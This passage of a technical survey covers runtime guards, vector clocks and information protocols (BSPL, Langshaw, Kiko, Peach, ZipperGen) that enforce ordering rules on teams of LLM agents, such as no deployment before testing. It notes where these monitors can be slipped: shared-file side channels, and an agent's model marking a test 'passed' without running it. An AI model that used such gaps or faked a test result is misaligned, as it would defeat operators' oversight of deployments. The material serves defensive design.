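The proof goes through the events one at a time and shows that every counter equals the number of visible events and every table entry describes the latest of them. Receiving a message is the only difficult case. When Deployer receives a message, the Tester events it could already see are an initial part of Tester's sequence, and so are the ones visible to the sender. The longer part contains the shorter, so it is correct to take the higher counter and the table entries that belong to it.

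Lean, a program that checks proofs, has verified the theorem together with the definitions of runs, formulas and monitor updates. The verified version represents the tables as mathematical functions and doesn't cover finite tables, executable evaluation of the formulas or the bounds on size, so the Python code that agents run could still contain errors. The theorem also takes the stored values as given, so it doesn't protect against Tester's model setting the status to "passed" without running a test.

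In addition to the proof, there is a working implementation of the guards. Bollig measured its running time and how much data it adds to messages. The paper calls this evaluation preliminary and leaves testing on more workflows to future work. The measurements cover only the guards' overhead, so how many bad deployments the guards would prevent in a real team is an open question.

### When agents share a memory

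Bollig's model assumes that agents exchange messages over dedicated channels and that each has its own memory. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Systems* (2026) starts from the fact that many teams of agents instead share state through memory stores, searchable indexes and lists of available tools.

Suppose Tester writes its failure to a shared file and Deployer reads the file before deciding. No message has arrived, so Deployer's clock and tables don't change. Deployer's language model now has the failure in its context, but the guard still permits the deployment based on the earlier pass. Conversely, if Tester reports its pass only in the file, the guard will block a deployment that should go ahead.

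The remedy is to make the clocks also follow the additional happens-before edge in such teams, which runs from a write to a later read of the written value. Sen, Roşu and Agha used edges of this kind for Java programs whose threads share variables, ordering each write of a variable before the reads that follow it, up to the next write. In *Decentralized runtime analysis of multithreaded applications* (2006), Sen, Vardhan and colleagues used a mechanism similar to vector clocks to monitor such programs without a central observer.

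When agents share a file, a write must store the writer's clock and tables with the new content. A read must return them with the content, and the reader's monitor merges them as if they had come in a message. The file system has to update the content and the attached data together. Otherwise, Deployer might read the new content with the old clock. When Scanner adds a line to a file that already contains a line from Tester, the attached data of both must be merged, because a reader learns from both lines.

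As with a gate, all access has to go through tools that do this. Otherwise the edge is missing, and the operators have to reconstruct what Deployer has read. The same happens when one agent changes an outside website and another looks at it, since the site has nowhere to store a clock.

Bollig's theorem as stated doesn't cover this extension, because its definition of a run allows each message at most one receipt, whereas any number of agents can read the same write. The argument for receipts still appears to work, because it requires only that each receipt has one source and obtains the data stored there. Operators who want to use the theorem unchanged can represent the file as another agent, where writes are messages to it and reads are requests it answers.

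The two solutions differ when one write replaces another. Suppose Tester writes "failed", and Scanner, without reading the file, overwrites it with "cleared" before Deployer reads it. If edges run only from each write to the reads that return it, Deployer's causal past includes Scanner's write but not the failure. If the file counts as an agent, its clock includes Tester's write, so reading the file adds the failure to Deployer's causal past and the guard blocks the deployment, which is safer here. But if the rule is that Tester must not influence Deployer, treating the file as an agent will register an influence even though Tester's text was gone before Deployer read the file.

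## Protocols stated by what must be known, not by the order of messages

Bollig's guards check what an agent has learned before it takes one particular step. Information protocols apply the same idea to every message. For each one, the designer specifies what the sender must already know, what it must not know yet, and what new information the message creates. The designer doesn't specify an order, so any order among the messages follows from who needs which information.

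### Messages in BSPL

Singh (2011), in *Information-Driven Interaction-Oriented Programming*, introduced BSPL, the "Blindingly Simple Protocol Language". A BSPL protocol consists of

- roles, such as Buyer and Seller, which agents take on;
- parameters, which are the pieces of information to exchange, such as an item or a price;
- message schemas, each with a name, a sender, a receiver and some of the parameters;
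- a key, which is one or more parameters whose values identify a single run of the protocol, as an order number does.

Within a schema, each parameter has one of three labels, which Singh calls adornments:

- "in": the sender must already know the value.
- "out": the sender must not know a value yet, and creates one by sending the message.
- "nil": the sender must not know a value, and the message doesn't create one.

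An agent knows a parameter if it has sent or received a message containing its value. Let K be the set of parameters that an agent knows for a given value of the key. The agent may send a message m if

in(m) ⊆ K and K ∩ (out(m) ∪ nil(m)) = ∅.

The causality condition is that sending m adds out(m) to the sender's K, and receiving m adds in(m) and out(m) to the receiver's K. The integrity condition is that, for each value of the key, no parameter ever gets more than one value anywhere in the system.

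An agent can check causality from its own messages alone. It may receive any message at any time, and a late or repeated message does no harm, because values never change.

### Two possible runs and an impossible one

Singh (2012), in *Semantics and Verification of Information-Based Protocols*, gives a purchase protocol whose key is ID:

| Message | From → to | in | out |
|---|---|---|---|
| rfq (request for a quote) | Buyer → Seller | – | ID, item |
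| quote | Seller → Buyer | ID, item | price |
| accept | Buyer → Seller | ID, item, price | address, response |
| reject | Buyer → Seller | ID, item, price | outcome, response |
| ship | Seller → Shipper | ID, item, address | – |
| deliver | Shipper → Buyer | ID, item, address | outcome |

A run is complete once ID, item, price and outcome all have values.

In the first run, Buyer asks for figs under ID 1. Seller could not have sent a quote for ID 1 earlier because it didn't know the item. After receiving the request, Seller quotes $10. Buyer accepts and creates an address, Seller passes the address to Shipper, and Shipper delivers. Each message supplies something that the next one needs, so the order is rfq, quote, accept, ship, deliver.

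The second run starts the same way, but Buyer rejects the quote. The rejection creates the outcome, so the run is complete after three messages.

The protocol rules out a run in which Buyer rejects the quote and Shipper delivers anyway, even though nobody tells Shipper about the rejection. Shipper needs an address to deliver, and only "accept" creates one. Both "accept" and "reject" create the response, so after sending either message, Buyer knows the response and can't send the other.

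If only one message creates a parameter and another message needs it, the first must happen before the second. An "in" label is therefore a required dependency in the strong sense.

Two messages can be sent in either order if neither needs information from the other. Chopra, Christie and Singh (2025), in *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols*, describe a protocol in which Buyer requests an item, after which Buyer may pay and Seller may ship without either waiting for the other. Because the payment repeats the ID and item from the request, Seller can ship after receiving the payment even if the request hasn't arrived yet. The three sends and three receipts can occur in 12 different orders.

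Sometimes the order of messages is only a convention. Customers pay first in a fast-food restaurant and last in a traditional one, although the cook doesn't need the payment to cook. To enforce such an order in BSPL, the designer has to add a parameter, such as a receipt that the payment creates and the delivery requires.

### When two agents create the same information

Integrity is harder to guarantee than causality when two agents can create the same parameter. Suppose Buyer places an order, after which Buyer may cancel it and Seller may send the goods. Either message creates the parameter "outcome". If Buyer cancels while Seller is sending the goods, both agents obey causality, but the outcome gets two values.

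Singh calls a protocol safe if this can't happen. In the purchase protocol, Buyer's "reject" and Shipper's "deliver" both create the outcome, but an earlier choice by Buyer excludes one of them. If the designer removes the response parameter, Buyer can send both "accept" and "reject", and the protocol becomes unsafe. A sensible buyer wouldn't do this, but the protocol is supposed to work for any agents that follow it.

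A protocol is live if every run can still reach completion, whatever the agents have done so far. A purchase protocol without the "ship" message is not live. A purchase can end in a rejection, but an accepted order gets stuck because Shipper never learns the address.

Designers can check both properties before anyone has written an agent. Singh translates the protocol into logical clauses (99 for the purchase protocol), and a solver searches for a run that breaks the property being checked. Tango, a later checker in the toolsuite, examines a few representative runs instead of every message order. For the protocol with 12 message orders, one representative run is enough, and the check takes about a millisecond.

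### The deployment rule in BSPL

The rule for the four-agent team could look like this, with the version as the key:

| Message | From → to | in | out |
|---|---|---|---|
| edit | Editor → Tester | – | version, code |
| copy | Editor → Scanner | version, code | – |
| pass | Tester → Deployer | version, code | verdict, approval |
| fail | Tester → Editor | version, code | verdict |
| clear | Scanner → Deployer | version, code | clearance |
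| deploy | Deployer → Editor | version, code, approval, clearance | release |

The deployer can deploy version 7 only after it has received both an approval and a clearance for version 7, in either order. An approval for version 6 doesn't count.

Since "pass" and "fail" both create the verdict, Tester can send only one of them per version, which rules out a late failure report. If the operators want to test the same version repeatedly, they can add a test number to the key, but late failure reports then become possible again.

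The "nil" label can express a forbidden dependency. If the operators add "nil verdict" to the "clear" message, Scanner can't clear a version after receiving Tester's verdict on it.

### Actions instead of messages: Langshaw

In BSPL, even a deployment needs a recipient, and telling two agents about an edit takes two messages. Singh, Christie and Chopra (2024), in *Langshaw*, replace messages with actions that have a performer but no recipient. The purchase protocol then consists of these actions:

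- Buyer: RFQ(ID, item), Accept(ID, item, price, address), Reject(ID, Quote)
- Seller: Quote(ID, item, price), Instruct(ID, Accept, item, address, fee)
- Shipper: Deliver(ID, Instruct, item, address)

If an action lists another action's name among its attributes, the other action must already have occurred. Buyer can therefore reject only after a quote. A separate line defines when the protocol is complete, in this case "Reject or Deliver".

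Langshaw has no "in" and "out" labels. If an attribute already has a value for the given ID, every action must use that value. If it has none, the agent performing the action may create one, provided it has "sayso" over the attribute, meaning the authority to set it. In the purchase protocol, only Buyer has sayso over the address and only Seller over the fee. Both have sayso over the item and the price, but Buyer has priority for the item and Seller for the price.

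Priority matters only when two agents try to set the same attribute in the same step. If Buyer requests figs and Seller offers jam under the same ID in one step, Buyer's action succeeds and Seller's has no effect. If Seller made its offer earlier, Buyer has to keep jam as the item or use a new ID. Two actions can also block each other. If Buyer attempts an Accept and Seller attempts a Quote in the same step, each with its own new item and price, both fail because Buyer has priority over the item and Seller has priority over the price.

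### What "nono" and "nogo" forbid

Langshaw also has two kinds of conflict between actions. Both apply within one run, that is, for the same value of the key.

| Conflict | a, then b | b, then a | a and b in the same step |
|---|---|---|---|
| nono a b | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| nogo a ↛ b | forbidden | allowed | allowed |

"Nono" is the mutual exclusion ¬(F a ∧ F b) from the catalogue of temporal formulas, and "nogo" is "never b after a", G(a ⇒ ¬F b). These equivalences hold except for simultaneous actions, which a log can't represent. The purchase protocol has a nono between Accept and Reject and another between Reject and Deliver. A nogo from Reject to Instruct stops Seller from instructing Shipper after a rejection, but allows a rejection after the instruction or in the same step. Singh and colleagues include this nogo only as an illustration, since Instruct already requires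 Accept, which rules out Reject.

Langshaw can't prevent every violation of a nono while a protocol is running. It blocks an action if a conflicting one has already occurred, and it stops a single agent from performing both in one step. But if two agents perform the conflicting actions in the same step, both succeed. A protocol is safe if this never happens. The purchase protocol is safe because Shipper can deliver only after an Accept, which rules out a Reject. Without the nono between Accept and Reject, Buyer could accept the quote, wait for Seller to instruct Shipper, and then reject the quote just as Shipper delivers.

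Liveness again means that no run gets stuck before completion. If nobody had sayso over the fee, for example, Seller could never perform Instruct, so an accepted order would get stuck.

To test both properties, Singh and colleagues build a tree of the states that a run can reach. They save work by exploring only one order for actions that don't affect each other, which is also the idea behind traces. On a laptop, testing liveness took less than a second on average for each of 13 protocols.

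### Turning actions back into messages

The rules above assume a common record in which all agents see each action at once. Agents that exchange messages have no such record, so Singh and colleagues translate Langshaw protocols into BSPL.

The BSPL translation replaces Buyer's priority in naming the item with a permission that Buyer can give Seller. Seller can't tell whether Buyer is about to name an item, so the protocol has Buyer act first. Buyer either names the item or creates an extra parameter that authorises Seller to name it.

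Conflicts become "nil" labels. For a nono, each of the two actions requires that its performer not know of the other, while for a nogo, only the blocked action has this requirement. Seller therefore can't perform Instruct once it knows of a Reject, but it can while the rejection is still in transit. This condition is slightly weaker than forbidding Reject → Instruct under happens-before, because a later message from Buyer could overtake the rejection, and Seller could then perform Instruct after receiving that message but before learning of the Reject.

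Singh and colleagues argue that every run of the generated message protocol corresponds to a run with the common record. Their theorem doesn't cover the converse, and the message protocol can be less flexible. For example, Seller can make an unprompted offer with a common record, but with messages it first needs Buyer's permission to name the item.

### Programming the agents

*Kiko* (Christie, Singh and Chopra, 2023) presents a way to program agents for BSPL protocols. Each agent has an adapter, a program that records the agent's messages and works out which ones the agent may send next. The adapter offers each possible message as a form, with the known values filled in and the new ones left blank. The programmer writes "decision makers", which choose forms and fill in the blanks. For example, when Buyer receives a quote, its adapter offers one form for buying and one for rejecting. If a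 decision maker completes both, the adapter sends neither.

The decision makers never deal with the order in which messages arrive. If Seller withdraws a quote and the withdrawal arrives before the quote, the adapter records the withdrawal and never offers the form for buying. Kiko can therefore run over UDP, a basic internet transport that may lose messages or deliver them out of order.

The designer can also change how information reaches an agent without changing the agent's decision logic. Suppose Seller may deliver once it knows of a payment, and the payment parameter at first arrives in a message from Buyer. The designer later lets Buyer pay through a bank, so the same parameter arrives from the bank. Seller's adapter offers the delivery form in both cases, so the programmer doesn't have to change Seller's decision maker.

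*Peach* (Chopra, Christie and Singh, 2026) presents a way to program agents for Langshaw protocols. The programmer writes the agent in terms of actions and selects the means of communication separately. The Peach adapter can work through messages or shared memory.

*Strabo* (Christie, Singh and Chopra, June 2026) applies Langshaw and Peach to the Universal Commerce Protocol, a Google-led standard for AI agents that shop on a user's behalf. The standard describes its operations in prose and data formats. It doesn't specify, for example, that a customer's agent should wait for the reply to one operation before starting the next. If the agent doesn't wait, a request to complete a purchase could arrive before an earlier update to the order.

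Christie and colleagues wrote a Langshaw version of the checkout and a proxy that translates its actions into web requests. Their agent completed checkouts with Google's sample merchant server. The customer's agent took 97 lines of code and the proxy another 163, compared with 915 for Google's sample client.

The checkout has no conflict rule between Complete and Cancel, so the customer's agent can attempt both at once. The outcome then depends on the settings of the server that keeps the common record. With one setting the first action to arrive wins, and with another the merchant's agent may receive both and decide which to honour. Since the customer's agent performs both actions, a nono between them would be safe and would make the outcome the same under either setting, but the customer could then no longer cancel after trying to complete the purchase.

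Christie and colleagues suggest that a language model could choose among the enabled actions, but the agents in their test were conventional Python programs. The adapter would show a model the list of permitted actions before it chooses, whereas a gate refuses a forbidden call after the model has proposed it. Whether models complete more tasks with such a list is an open question. As with Bollig's guards, a false approval from Tester's model would still let the deployment through.

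### Five protocol languages compared

*An Evaluation of Communication Protocol Languages for Engineering Multiagent Systems* (Chopra, Christie and Singh, 2020) compares BSPL with four languages that specify the order of messages. Scribble uses session types, which describe the sequence of messages that each program may send and receive. Trace-C and Trace-F build protocols from expressions for sequence, choice and interleaving. HAPN uses state machines that can contain other state machines.

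For each criterion, Chopra and colleagues wrote the smallest protocols they could find that test it:

| Criterion | What the test requires | Scribble | Trace-C | Trace-F | HAPN | BSPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concurrency | Payment and shipment may cross in transit | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Extensibility | Seller takes part in two unrelated protocols | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Instances | Several price requests are open at once | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Yes |
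| Integrity | Request and offer name the same item | No | No | Partial | Partial | Yes |
| Social meaning | Each payment matches the commitment it fulfils | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Yes |
| Asynchrony | Senders don't wait for receivers | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Unordered delivery | Messages may overtake each other | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The verdicts for Trace-F assume first-in-first-out delivery between each pair of agents.

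In the concurrency test's protocol, Buyer may pay and Seller may ship in either order. Scribble and the two trace languages express "either order" as a choice between payment first and shipment first. If Buyer chooses to wait for the shipment and Seller chooses to wait for the payment, both wait forever. The languages therefore reject the protocol as not realisable, meaning that agents each following their own part can't reliably produce the specified runs. HAPN accepts both orders but treats sending and receiving as a single event, so two messages can't cross. BSPL needs no such choice, because each agent may act once it has the information it needs.

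### Why correctness shouldn't depend on delivery order

Chopra and colleagues also propose as a design principle that agents should be able to follow a protocol correctly without any guarantee about the order in which messages arrive. They derive it from the end-to-end argument, which Saltzer, Reed and Clark formulated for computer networks in 1984. According to that argument, if only the programs at the two ends of a connection can fully ensure something, they have to do so even when the network provides a partial guarantee.

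First-in-first-out delivery is a partial guarantee of this kind. If Buyer sends Seller "I want this item" and then "I will pay this amount", the messages arrive in that order. But suppose Buyer accepts an offer and then tells a bank to pay Seller. The bank's transfer can reach Seller before the acceptance does. First-in-first-out delivery doesn't prevent this, because each channel carries at most one message in each direction.

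The guarantee can also be stronger than necessary. If Buyer sends Seller a greeting and then an unrelated order, a delay to the greeting holds up the order. Some small devices can't store messages for sorting, and the extra delay is a drawback in fast financial transactions.

In BSPL, Seller can receive the acceptance and the transfer in either order. If Seller must not ship until it has received both, the designer gives the shipping message an "in" parameter from each of those two messages.

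### The case for specifying order

Of the five languages, only BSPL passes every test. Singh, who designed BSPL, wrote the comparison with two others. The criteria come from a model of multi-agent systems in which agents must be able to accept any properly sent message whenever it arrives. BSPL was designed to fit this model, so the table mainly shows how far the other languages depart from it.

Some of the verdicts depend on definitions. In the bank example, Scribble leaves the transfer in a queue until the acceptance arrives, and the purchase goes ahead correctly. Chopra and colleagues object that Seller might have wanted to use the news of the transfer sooner. Scribble does restrict Seller in this way, but many programs lose nothing by waiting.

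Session types also have advantages that the comparison doesn't cover. Scribble gives each programmer a local sequence to follow and is implemented in common languages such as Java and Python. Chopra and colleagues concede that Scribble and the trace languages might do better in a comparison of what tools can verify, including whether each agent's own program is correct.

Part of the case for state machines is readability. HAPN protocols are diagrams, and HAPN's designers tested how easily users could read and write them. They described BSPL as "more of a core calculus than a usable notation". HAPN assumes that sending and receiving happen together, which is unrealistic for independent companies on the internet. The assumption is more reasonable for a team whose actions all pass through one gate, because the gate already handles them one at a time.

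State machines also let values change, whereas BSPL and Langshaw require a new key value for each revision. In the simpler of Strabo's two checkout protocols, a customer who wants to change an order must cancel it and create another, so an observer can't distinguish a change of address from a lost sale. The other protocol avoids this by adding a version number to the key. Requiring new keys is inconvenient, but it means agents never have to check whether a value they received is still current for that version.

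### What is still tied to messages

A BSPL protocol doesn't depend on the order or speed of delivery, but it specifies who sends each piece of information to whom. If Tester starts reporting to an orchestrator instead of Deployer, the operators have to change the schemas, even though Deployer still needs the same approval. The protocol represents the deployment itself only as a message. Singh allows messages to stand for physical actions, such as delivering a package, but someone has to make sure that the message and the action occur together.

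Langshaw removes recipients from the protocol, and Peach lets the same action be communicated by message or through shared memory. Together they come close to a constraint independent of communication. The remaining assumption is that agents learn of each other's actions through the adapters.

Singh makes this assumption explicit for BSPL, stating that there are no hidden flows of causality because there are no hidden flows of information. If there were, he writes, basing interactions on protocols would itself be in question. Chopra and colleagues likewise exclude private agreements between agents about when to send a message, because a new agent that knew only the protocol would not fit in.

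AI agents that share a code repository or a file system routinely violate this assumption. The effect depends on the label. Suppose Deployer reads Tester's approval in a shared file, but the message with the approval never arrives. Deployer's adapter doesn't count the approval as known, so it won't offer the deployment. An "in" condition therefore fails safely, though the deployment is delayed.

A "nil" condition fails in the opposite way, by permitting an action it should block. If Scanner must not know the verdict but reads it in Tester's working directory, its adapter still treats the verdict as unknown and lets Scanner clear the code. The run breaks the rule, and no adapter's record shows it. A nogo has the same weakness once it is translated into messages. Seller may have read about a rejection on a shared page, but its adapter still permits Instruct until the corresponding message arrives.

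A side channel can also hide a faulty protocol. In the race between cancelling an order and sending the goods, Seller might always check a shared status page before it ships, so the conflict might never occur in testing. If the operators then replace Seller with an agent that follows the protocol but doesn't check the page, the outcome can get two values.

As with vector clocks, operators can bring a shared file into the protocol by having the file tools report every read and write to the adapters. Peach's support for shared memory doesn't do this automatically, because it covers only the memory that the adapters use to coordinate. Even a complete record of who has read what doesn't show whether two edits to the same repository interfere with each other.

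## What changes when messages are delivered differently

The rule "no deployment before a test" means the same thing however messages travel. But agents following a workflow that prescribes the order of messages can work under one kind of delivery and get stuck under another, even if nobody changes their programs. Information protocols avoid this problem by letting agents use information in whatever order it arrives.

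### Seven communication models

A communication model defines which message deliveries are possible. Di Giusto and colleagues describe seven models, each as a set of message sequence charts. The table lists them from loosest to strictest, and "FIFO" means first-in-first-out.

| Model | Which deliveries are possible | Typical construction |
|---|---|---|
| Any order | A message can arrive at any time after its sending. | An unordered pool |
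| FIFO per pair | Messages from one agent to another arrive in the order of sending. | A queue for each ordered pair of agents |
| Causal | If one sending happens before another and both messages go to the same agent, they arrive in that order. | Extra data attached to messages |
| Mailbox | All messages to one agent arrive in the order of sending, whoever sent them. | One incoming queue per agent, as in the language Erlang |
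| Outbox | All messages from one agent arrive in the order of sending, whoever receives them. | One outgoing queue per agent |
| Bus | All messages arrive in the order of sending. | One queue for the whole team |
| Synchronous | Each message arrives at the moment of sending. | Sender and receiver wait for each other |

When Buyer accepts an offer and then tells a bank to pay, per-pair FIFO delivery lets the bank's transfer reach Seller before the acceptance. Causal delivery prevents this because Buyer sends the acceptance before sending the instruction that triggers the transfer.

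Mailboxes are stricter than causal delivery because they also put unrelated messages in order. Suppose Tester sends a report to Deployer and then one to Editor, while Scanner sends a report to Editor and then one to Deployer. Deployer receives Scanner's report first, and Editor receives Tester's first. Causal delivery allows this, since neither agent's messages happen before the other's. Mailboxes rule it out, because Deployer's order would mean that Scanner sent both reports before Tester sent either, and Editor's order would mean the opposite.

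Each set of charts in the table strictly contains the next. For mailboxes, outboxes and the bus, a chart belongs to the set if at least one of its linearisations respects the queues. For example, if Tester and Scanner each send Deployer a report and Deployer reads Tester's first, the chart belongs to the mailbox set because a mailbox allows the linearisation in which Tester also sends first. It doesn't matter that a mailbox rules out the linearisation in which Scanner sends first.

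This cannot happen under any-order, FIFO-per-pair or causal delivery. In each of these models, if one linearisation of a chart is possible, all of them are. Such models are called causally closed, which is the same idea as trace closure for rules.

Earlier researchers compared the models by the logs they allow and found that neither mailboxes nor outboxes were stricter. Suppose Tester sends Deployer a message, then Scanner sends one, and Deployer reads only Scanner's. Outboxes allow this log, but a mailbox doesn't, because Tester's message is ahead of Scanner's in the queue. However, Tester and Scanner send concurrently, so the same chart also has a log in which Tester sends last, and a mailbox allows that one. Di Giusto and colleagues prove that every chart possible with outboxes is also possible with mailboxes.

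### Refinement is the same under every model

In multiparty session types, a designer writes a global type, which describes the exchanges permitted among all the agents. Projection then produces each agent's local program by keeping only that agent's own sends and receipts. *On the Impact of the Communication Model on Realisability* (Di Giusto, Lozes and Urso, 2025) represents a global type as a finite automaton whose steps have the form "p sends m to q".

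One global type refines another if all its runs are also runs of the other. For example, if a protocol lets two clients publish messages through a broker, a version that lets only one of them publish refines the original. Di Giusto, Lozes and Urso prove that whether one type refines another doesn't depend on the communication model, provided the model allows all synchronous runs, even though a run can look different under each model.

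The proof compares sets of charts. A global type lists complete exchanges one after another, so agents can carry out each of its charts synchronously. If every run of G₁ is a run of G₂ under some model, this includes the synchronous runs, so every chart of G₁ is a chart of G₂. Conversely, if every chart of G₁ is a chart of G₂, then every linearisation of G₁'s charts that the model allows is a run of G₂. Refinement is therefore equivalent to containment between the two sets of charts, which doesn't depend on how messages are queued.

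Operators can check once that a new workflow stays within an approved one, and the result still holds when they change how messages are delivered. The check covers only the global descriptions of the workflows, which the agents still have to carry out.

### Two protocols that need different deliveries

A global type is realisable under a communication model if its local programs, run together, meet two conditions:

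- They produce exactly the runs that the global type specifies.
- They never deadlock, meaning that the agents can complete every partial run.

Di Giusto, Lozes and Urso give two small protocols for which the choice of communication model matters. Here they are with agents from the four-agent team.

In the fixed-order protocol, Tester sends Deployer a report, and then Scanner does the same. Projection gives Tester and Scanner one send each, and neither has to wait for the other. Deployer's program is to receive Tester's report and then Scanner's.

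With FIFO per pair, this always works. If Scanner sends first, its report waits in its own queue until Deployer has read Tester's. With a mailbox, Deployer has only one queue. If Scanner sends first, the Tester report that Deployer is waiting for is stuck behind Scanner's, and the team deadlocks.

In the agreed-order protocol, Tester first tells Scanner which of them will report first:

- If Tester goes first, it sends Deployer its report and tells Scanner that it has done so. Scanner then sends Deployer its own report.
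- If Scanner goes first, it sends Deployer its report and tells Tester that it has done so. Tester then sends Deployer its own report.

Deployer's program accepts the reports in either order, but the global type requires Deployer to read them in the order they were sent. A mailbox ensures this because its queue preserves that order. With FIFO per pair, Tester may send its report first, but the report may be delayed so that Deployer reads Scanner's first. The global type doesn't contain this run, even though every agent has followed its program. If the report sent second is supposed to take account of the first, and Deployer treats the last one it reads as final, Deployer will wrongly rely on the one sent first.

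The definitions also settle what happens under the other models:

| Model, from loosest to strictest | Fixed order | Agreed order |
|---|---|---|
| Any order | works | wrong order possible |
| FIFO per pair | works | wrong order possible |
| Causal | works | works |
| Mailbox | deadlock possible | works |
| Outbox | works | works |
| Bus | deadlock possible | works |
| Synchronous | works | works |

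A property is monotonic if making delivery stricter always preserves it, or if making delivery looser always does. Many useful properties are monotonic. For example, if no run of the team breaks the deployment rule with FIFO per pair, none does with mailboxes, because mailbox delivery is stricter and a stricter model only removes runs. Realisability is not monotonic, as the column for the fixed-order protocol shows. Deadlock-freedom requires that every partial run can be completed. A stricter model removes some of the partial runs that could get stuck, but it can also remove the only way to complete others.

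A deadlock doesn't violate the deployment rule, since a deadlocked team deploys nothing. If a change in message delivery causes a deadlock, operators who watch only their safety rules will see no violation, even though the agents no longer finish their work.

A task-scheduling protocol for three participants in *Implementability of Global Distributed Protocols modulo Network Architectures* (2026) shows the same pattern. The original version fails with FIFO per pair because one worker cannot distinguish two situations in which it should act differently. A repaired version works with FIFO per pair but fails with mailboxes. It works again if each mailbox becomes an unordered pool from which the recipient can take any message.

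The fixed-order protocol is simple to repair. Deployer needs both reports but doesn't need their order, so the designer can let it read them in either order. The protocol then also works with mailboxes. The agreed-order protocol needs more care because the order of its reports carries information. The designer could add each report's position in the sequence to the report itself, so that Deployer no longer has to infer it from the order of delivery.

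### Reduction to the synchronous case

If a global type is realisable under a model that allows all synchronous runs, the same local programs also realise it under the synchronous model. These programs cannot deviate from the global type in a synchronous run, because the other model allows the same run. A synchronous run also cannot get stuck, because the agents can complete it under the other model, the completed run follows one of the specified charts, and the agents can carry out the rest of that chart synchronously. The synchronous model is therefore a good first test, since a global type that is not realisable there is not realisable under any of these other models.

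For the opposite direction, Di Giusto, Lozes and Urso need the model to be causally closed. A global type is then realisable exactly when four conditions hold:

1. Every chart that the local programs produce is the beginning of a chart that agents could carry out synchronously.
2. When all agents have finished, no message is left unread.
3. The agents can complete every partial chart.
4. The global type is realisable under the synchronous model.

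The agreed-order protocol fails the first condition when messages are delivered in FIFO order between each pair of agents. In the faulty run, Tester's report would have to arrive before Scanner sends its own, but Deployer reads Tester's report after Scanner has sent its own.

The other conditions rule out different mistakes. Suppose an orchestrator forwards messages between Tester and Scanner, and each may stop whenever it has nothing more to send. If messages take time to arrive, Scanner can stop just before a forwarded message reaches it, which violates the second condition. Or suppose Tester and Scanner may each ask the other a question and then wait for the answer. Synchronous delivery lets only one of them ask at a time. With queues, both can ask at once, and then each waits for an answer the other is not ready to give, which violates the third condition.

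A computer can check the conditions only in some cases. Lohrey proved in 2003 that no algorithm can decide realisability for all global types with FIFO per pair. The hard part is determining whether the local programs can produce a chart that the global type excludes. Di Giusto, Lozes and Urso therefore assume that the designer also has a complement, a second global type that describes exactly the excluded synchronous charts. An algorithm can then search the complement for a chart that the local programs can produce.

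Given a complement, checking realisability takes polynomial memory for the synchronous model. For any order, FIFO per pair and causal delivery, it takes at most exponential memory. Some global types have no complement, but several common kinds do:

- With at most three agents, any two exchanges have an agent in common, so their order is always visible to someone. Swapping the accepting and non-accepting states of the automaton gives a complement.
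- The same swap works for any number of agents if the global type is trace-closed, where two exchanges count as independent when they have no agent in common.
- If a single agent is the sender in all the options at each choice, a complement exists that is only proportionally larger than the original.

The reduction doesn't cover mailboxes, the bus or queues of limited length, because these models are not causally closed. Di Giusto, Lozes and Urso leave them to future work. This gap matters for AI agents because mailboxes, which give each agent one queue for all its incoming messages, are a common design.

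### Zielonka's theorem

Zielonka proved in 1987 that if several agents can take part in one action together, they can carry out any trace-closed specification that a finite automaton can check.

In Muscholl's presentation of the theorem, each action has a domain, the set of processes that perform it jointly. Two actions are dependent if their domains share a process. Each process has its own finite set of local states. When an action occurs, the processes in its domain compare their states and update them together, while all other processes stay unchanged. By the theorem, one can take any trace-closed specification with a finite automaton and construct local states and updates that produce exactly the specified logs. Trace closure is necessary because two processes with no action in common cannot control which of them goes first.

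For the deployment rule, one can find such a system by hand. Let the domains be:

- t: Tester
- s: Scanner
- e: Editor, Tester and Scanner
- d: Deployer, Tester and Scanner

Then t and s are independent and all other pairs are dependent, as the operators declared. Tester and Scanner each have a state that is either "current" or "outdated" and starts as "outdated". A test makes Tester's state "current", a scan makes Scanner's "current", and an edit resets both to "outdated". A deployment is possible only if both are "current". Together, the four agents enforce the five-state monitor's rule, although none of them keeps a full log.

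Other specifications require the processes to store more information. *On the Control of Asynchronous Automata* (Gimbert, 2016) explains that processes meeting in a joint action can exchange all the information they have, including their whole causal pasts. Vector clocks track these pasts with counters that grow without bound. The difficult part of Zielonka's proof is showing that a fixed amount of memory is enough.

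That amount can be large. For n processes and an automaton with m states, the best construction that Muscholl cites needs up to 4^(n⁴) · m^(n²) local states per process. With four agents and the five-state monitor, this bound is about 2 × 10¹⁶⁵ states per process, compared with the two that were enough above. Nobody has to write out all these states, because an algorithm can compute each transition in polynomial time when a process needs it.

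Di Giusto, Lozes and Urso point out that three assumptions make Zielonka's problem easier than realisability for session types. More than two processes can take part in an action, they can exchange additional information while doing so, and the specification is trace-closed from the start. In session types, a message has one sender, one receiver and a fixed label, so the agents cannot add the information Deployer would need to work out which report came first.

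However, if Deployer can only send messages, a joint deployment requires Tester and Scanner to freeze their verdicts until it is over. Some shared-memory operations provide a joint action directly. Muscholl's example is compare-and-swap, which changes a variable only if it still has an expected value. It acts as a joint action of the program and the variable because the outcome depends on both and the program receives the result immediately.

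The theorem also assumes that the agents can refuse any action the specification doesn't allow. Constructing local programs is much harder when some actions, such as a test failing, are outside the agents' control, because the programs then have to reach their goal whatever the environment does. Gimbert gives an algorithm for certain classes of systems, for example those where the processes form a tree and joint actions involve only neighbouring processes. Even for these classes the problem has non-elementary complexity, and Gimbert expects no immediate practical use.

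### ZipperGen adds the missing messages

ZipperGen, the framework of Bollig and colleagues, automatically adds whatever messages the agents need to carry out a workflow, instead of testing whether the workflow is realisable.

Their simplest example has two agents and a loop:

while heads@A do { A: heads = toss(); B: step() }

Here "heads@A" means that agent A decides whether the loop continues, based on its own variable. As long as the last toss was heads, A tosses the coin again and B performs one step, so A and B must go through the same number of rounds. But the workflow contains no messages, so B has the same events whether A has tossed heads twice or ten times. Since an agent can learn about another only through a chain of messages, B cannot know when to stop, whichever communication model is used.

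ZipperGen solves this by adding control messages. The local programs become:

- A: While the last toss was heads, send B "continue" and toss again. Then send B "stop".
- B: Wait for a control message. After "continue", perform a step and wait for the next one. After "stop", leave the loop.

If the loop has three rounds, B receives "continue" three times and "stop" once.

The general projection follows the structure of the workflow. For each agent, it translates every part of the workflow separately:

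1. A message becomes a send in the sender's program and a receipt in the receiver's. The other agents' programs contain nothing for it.
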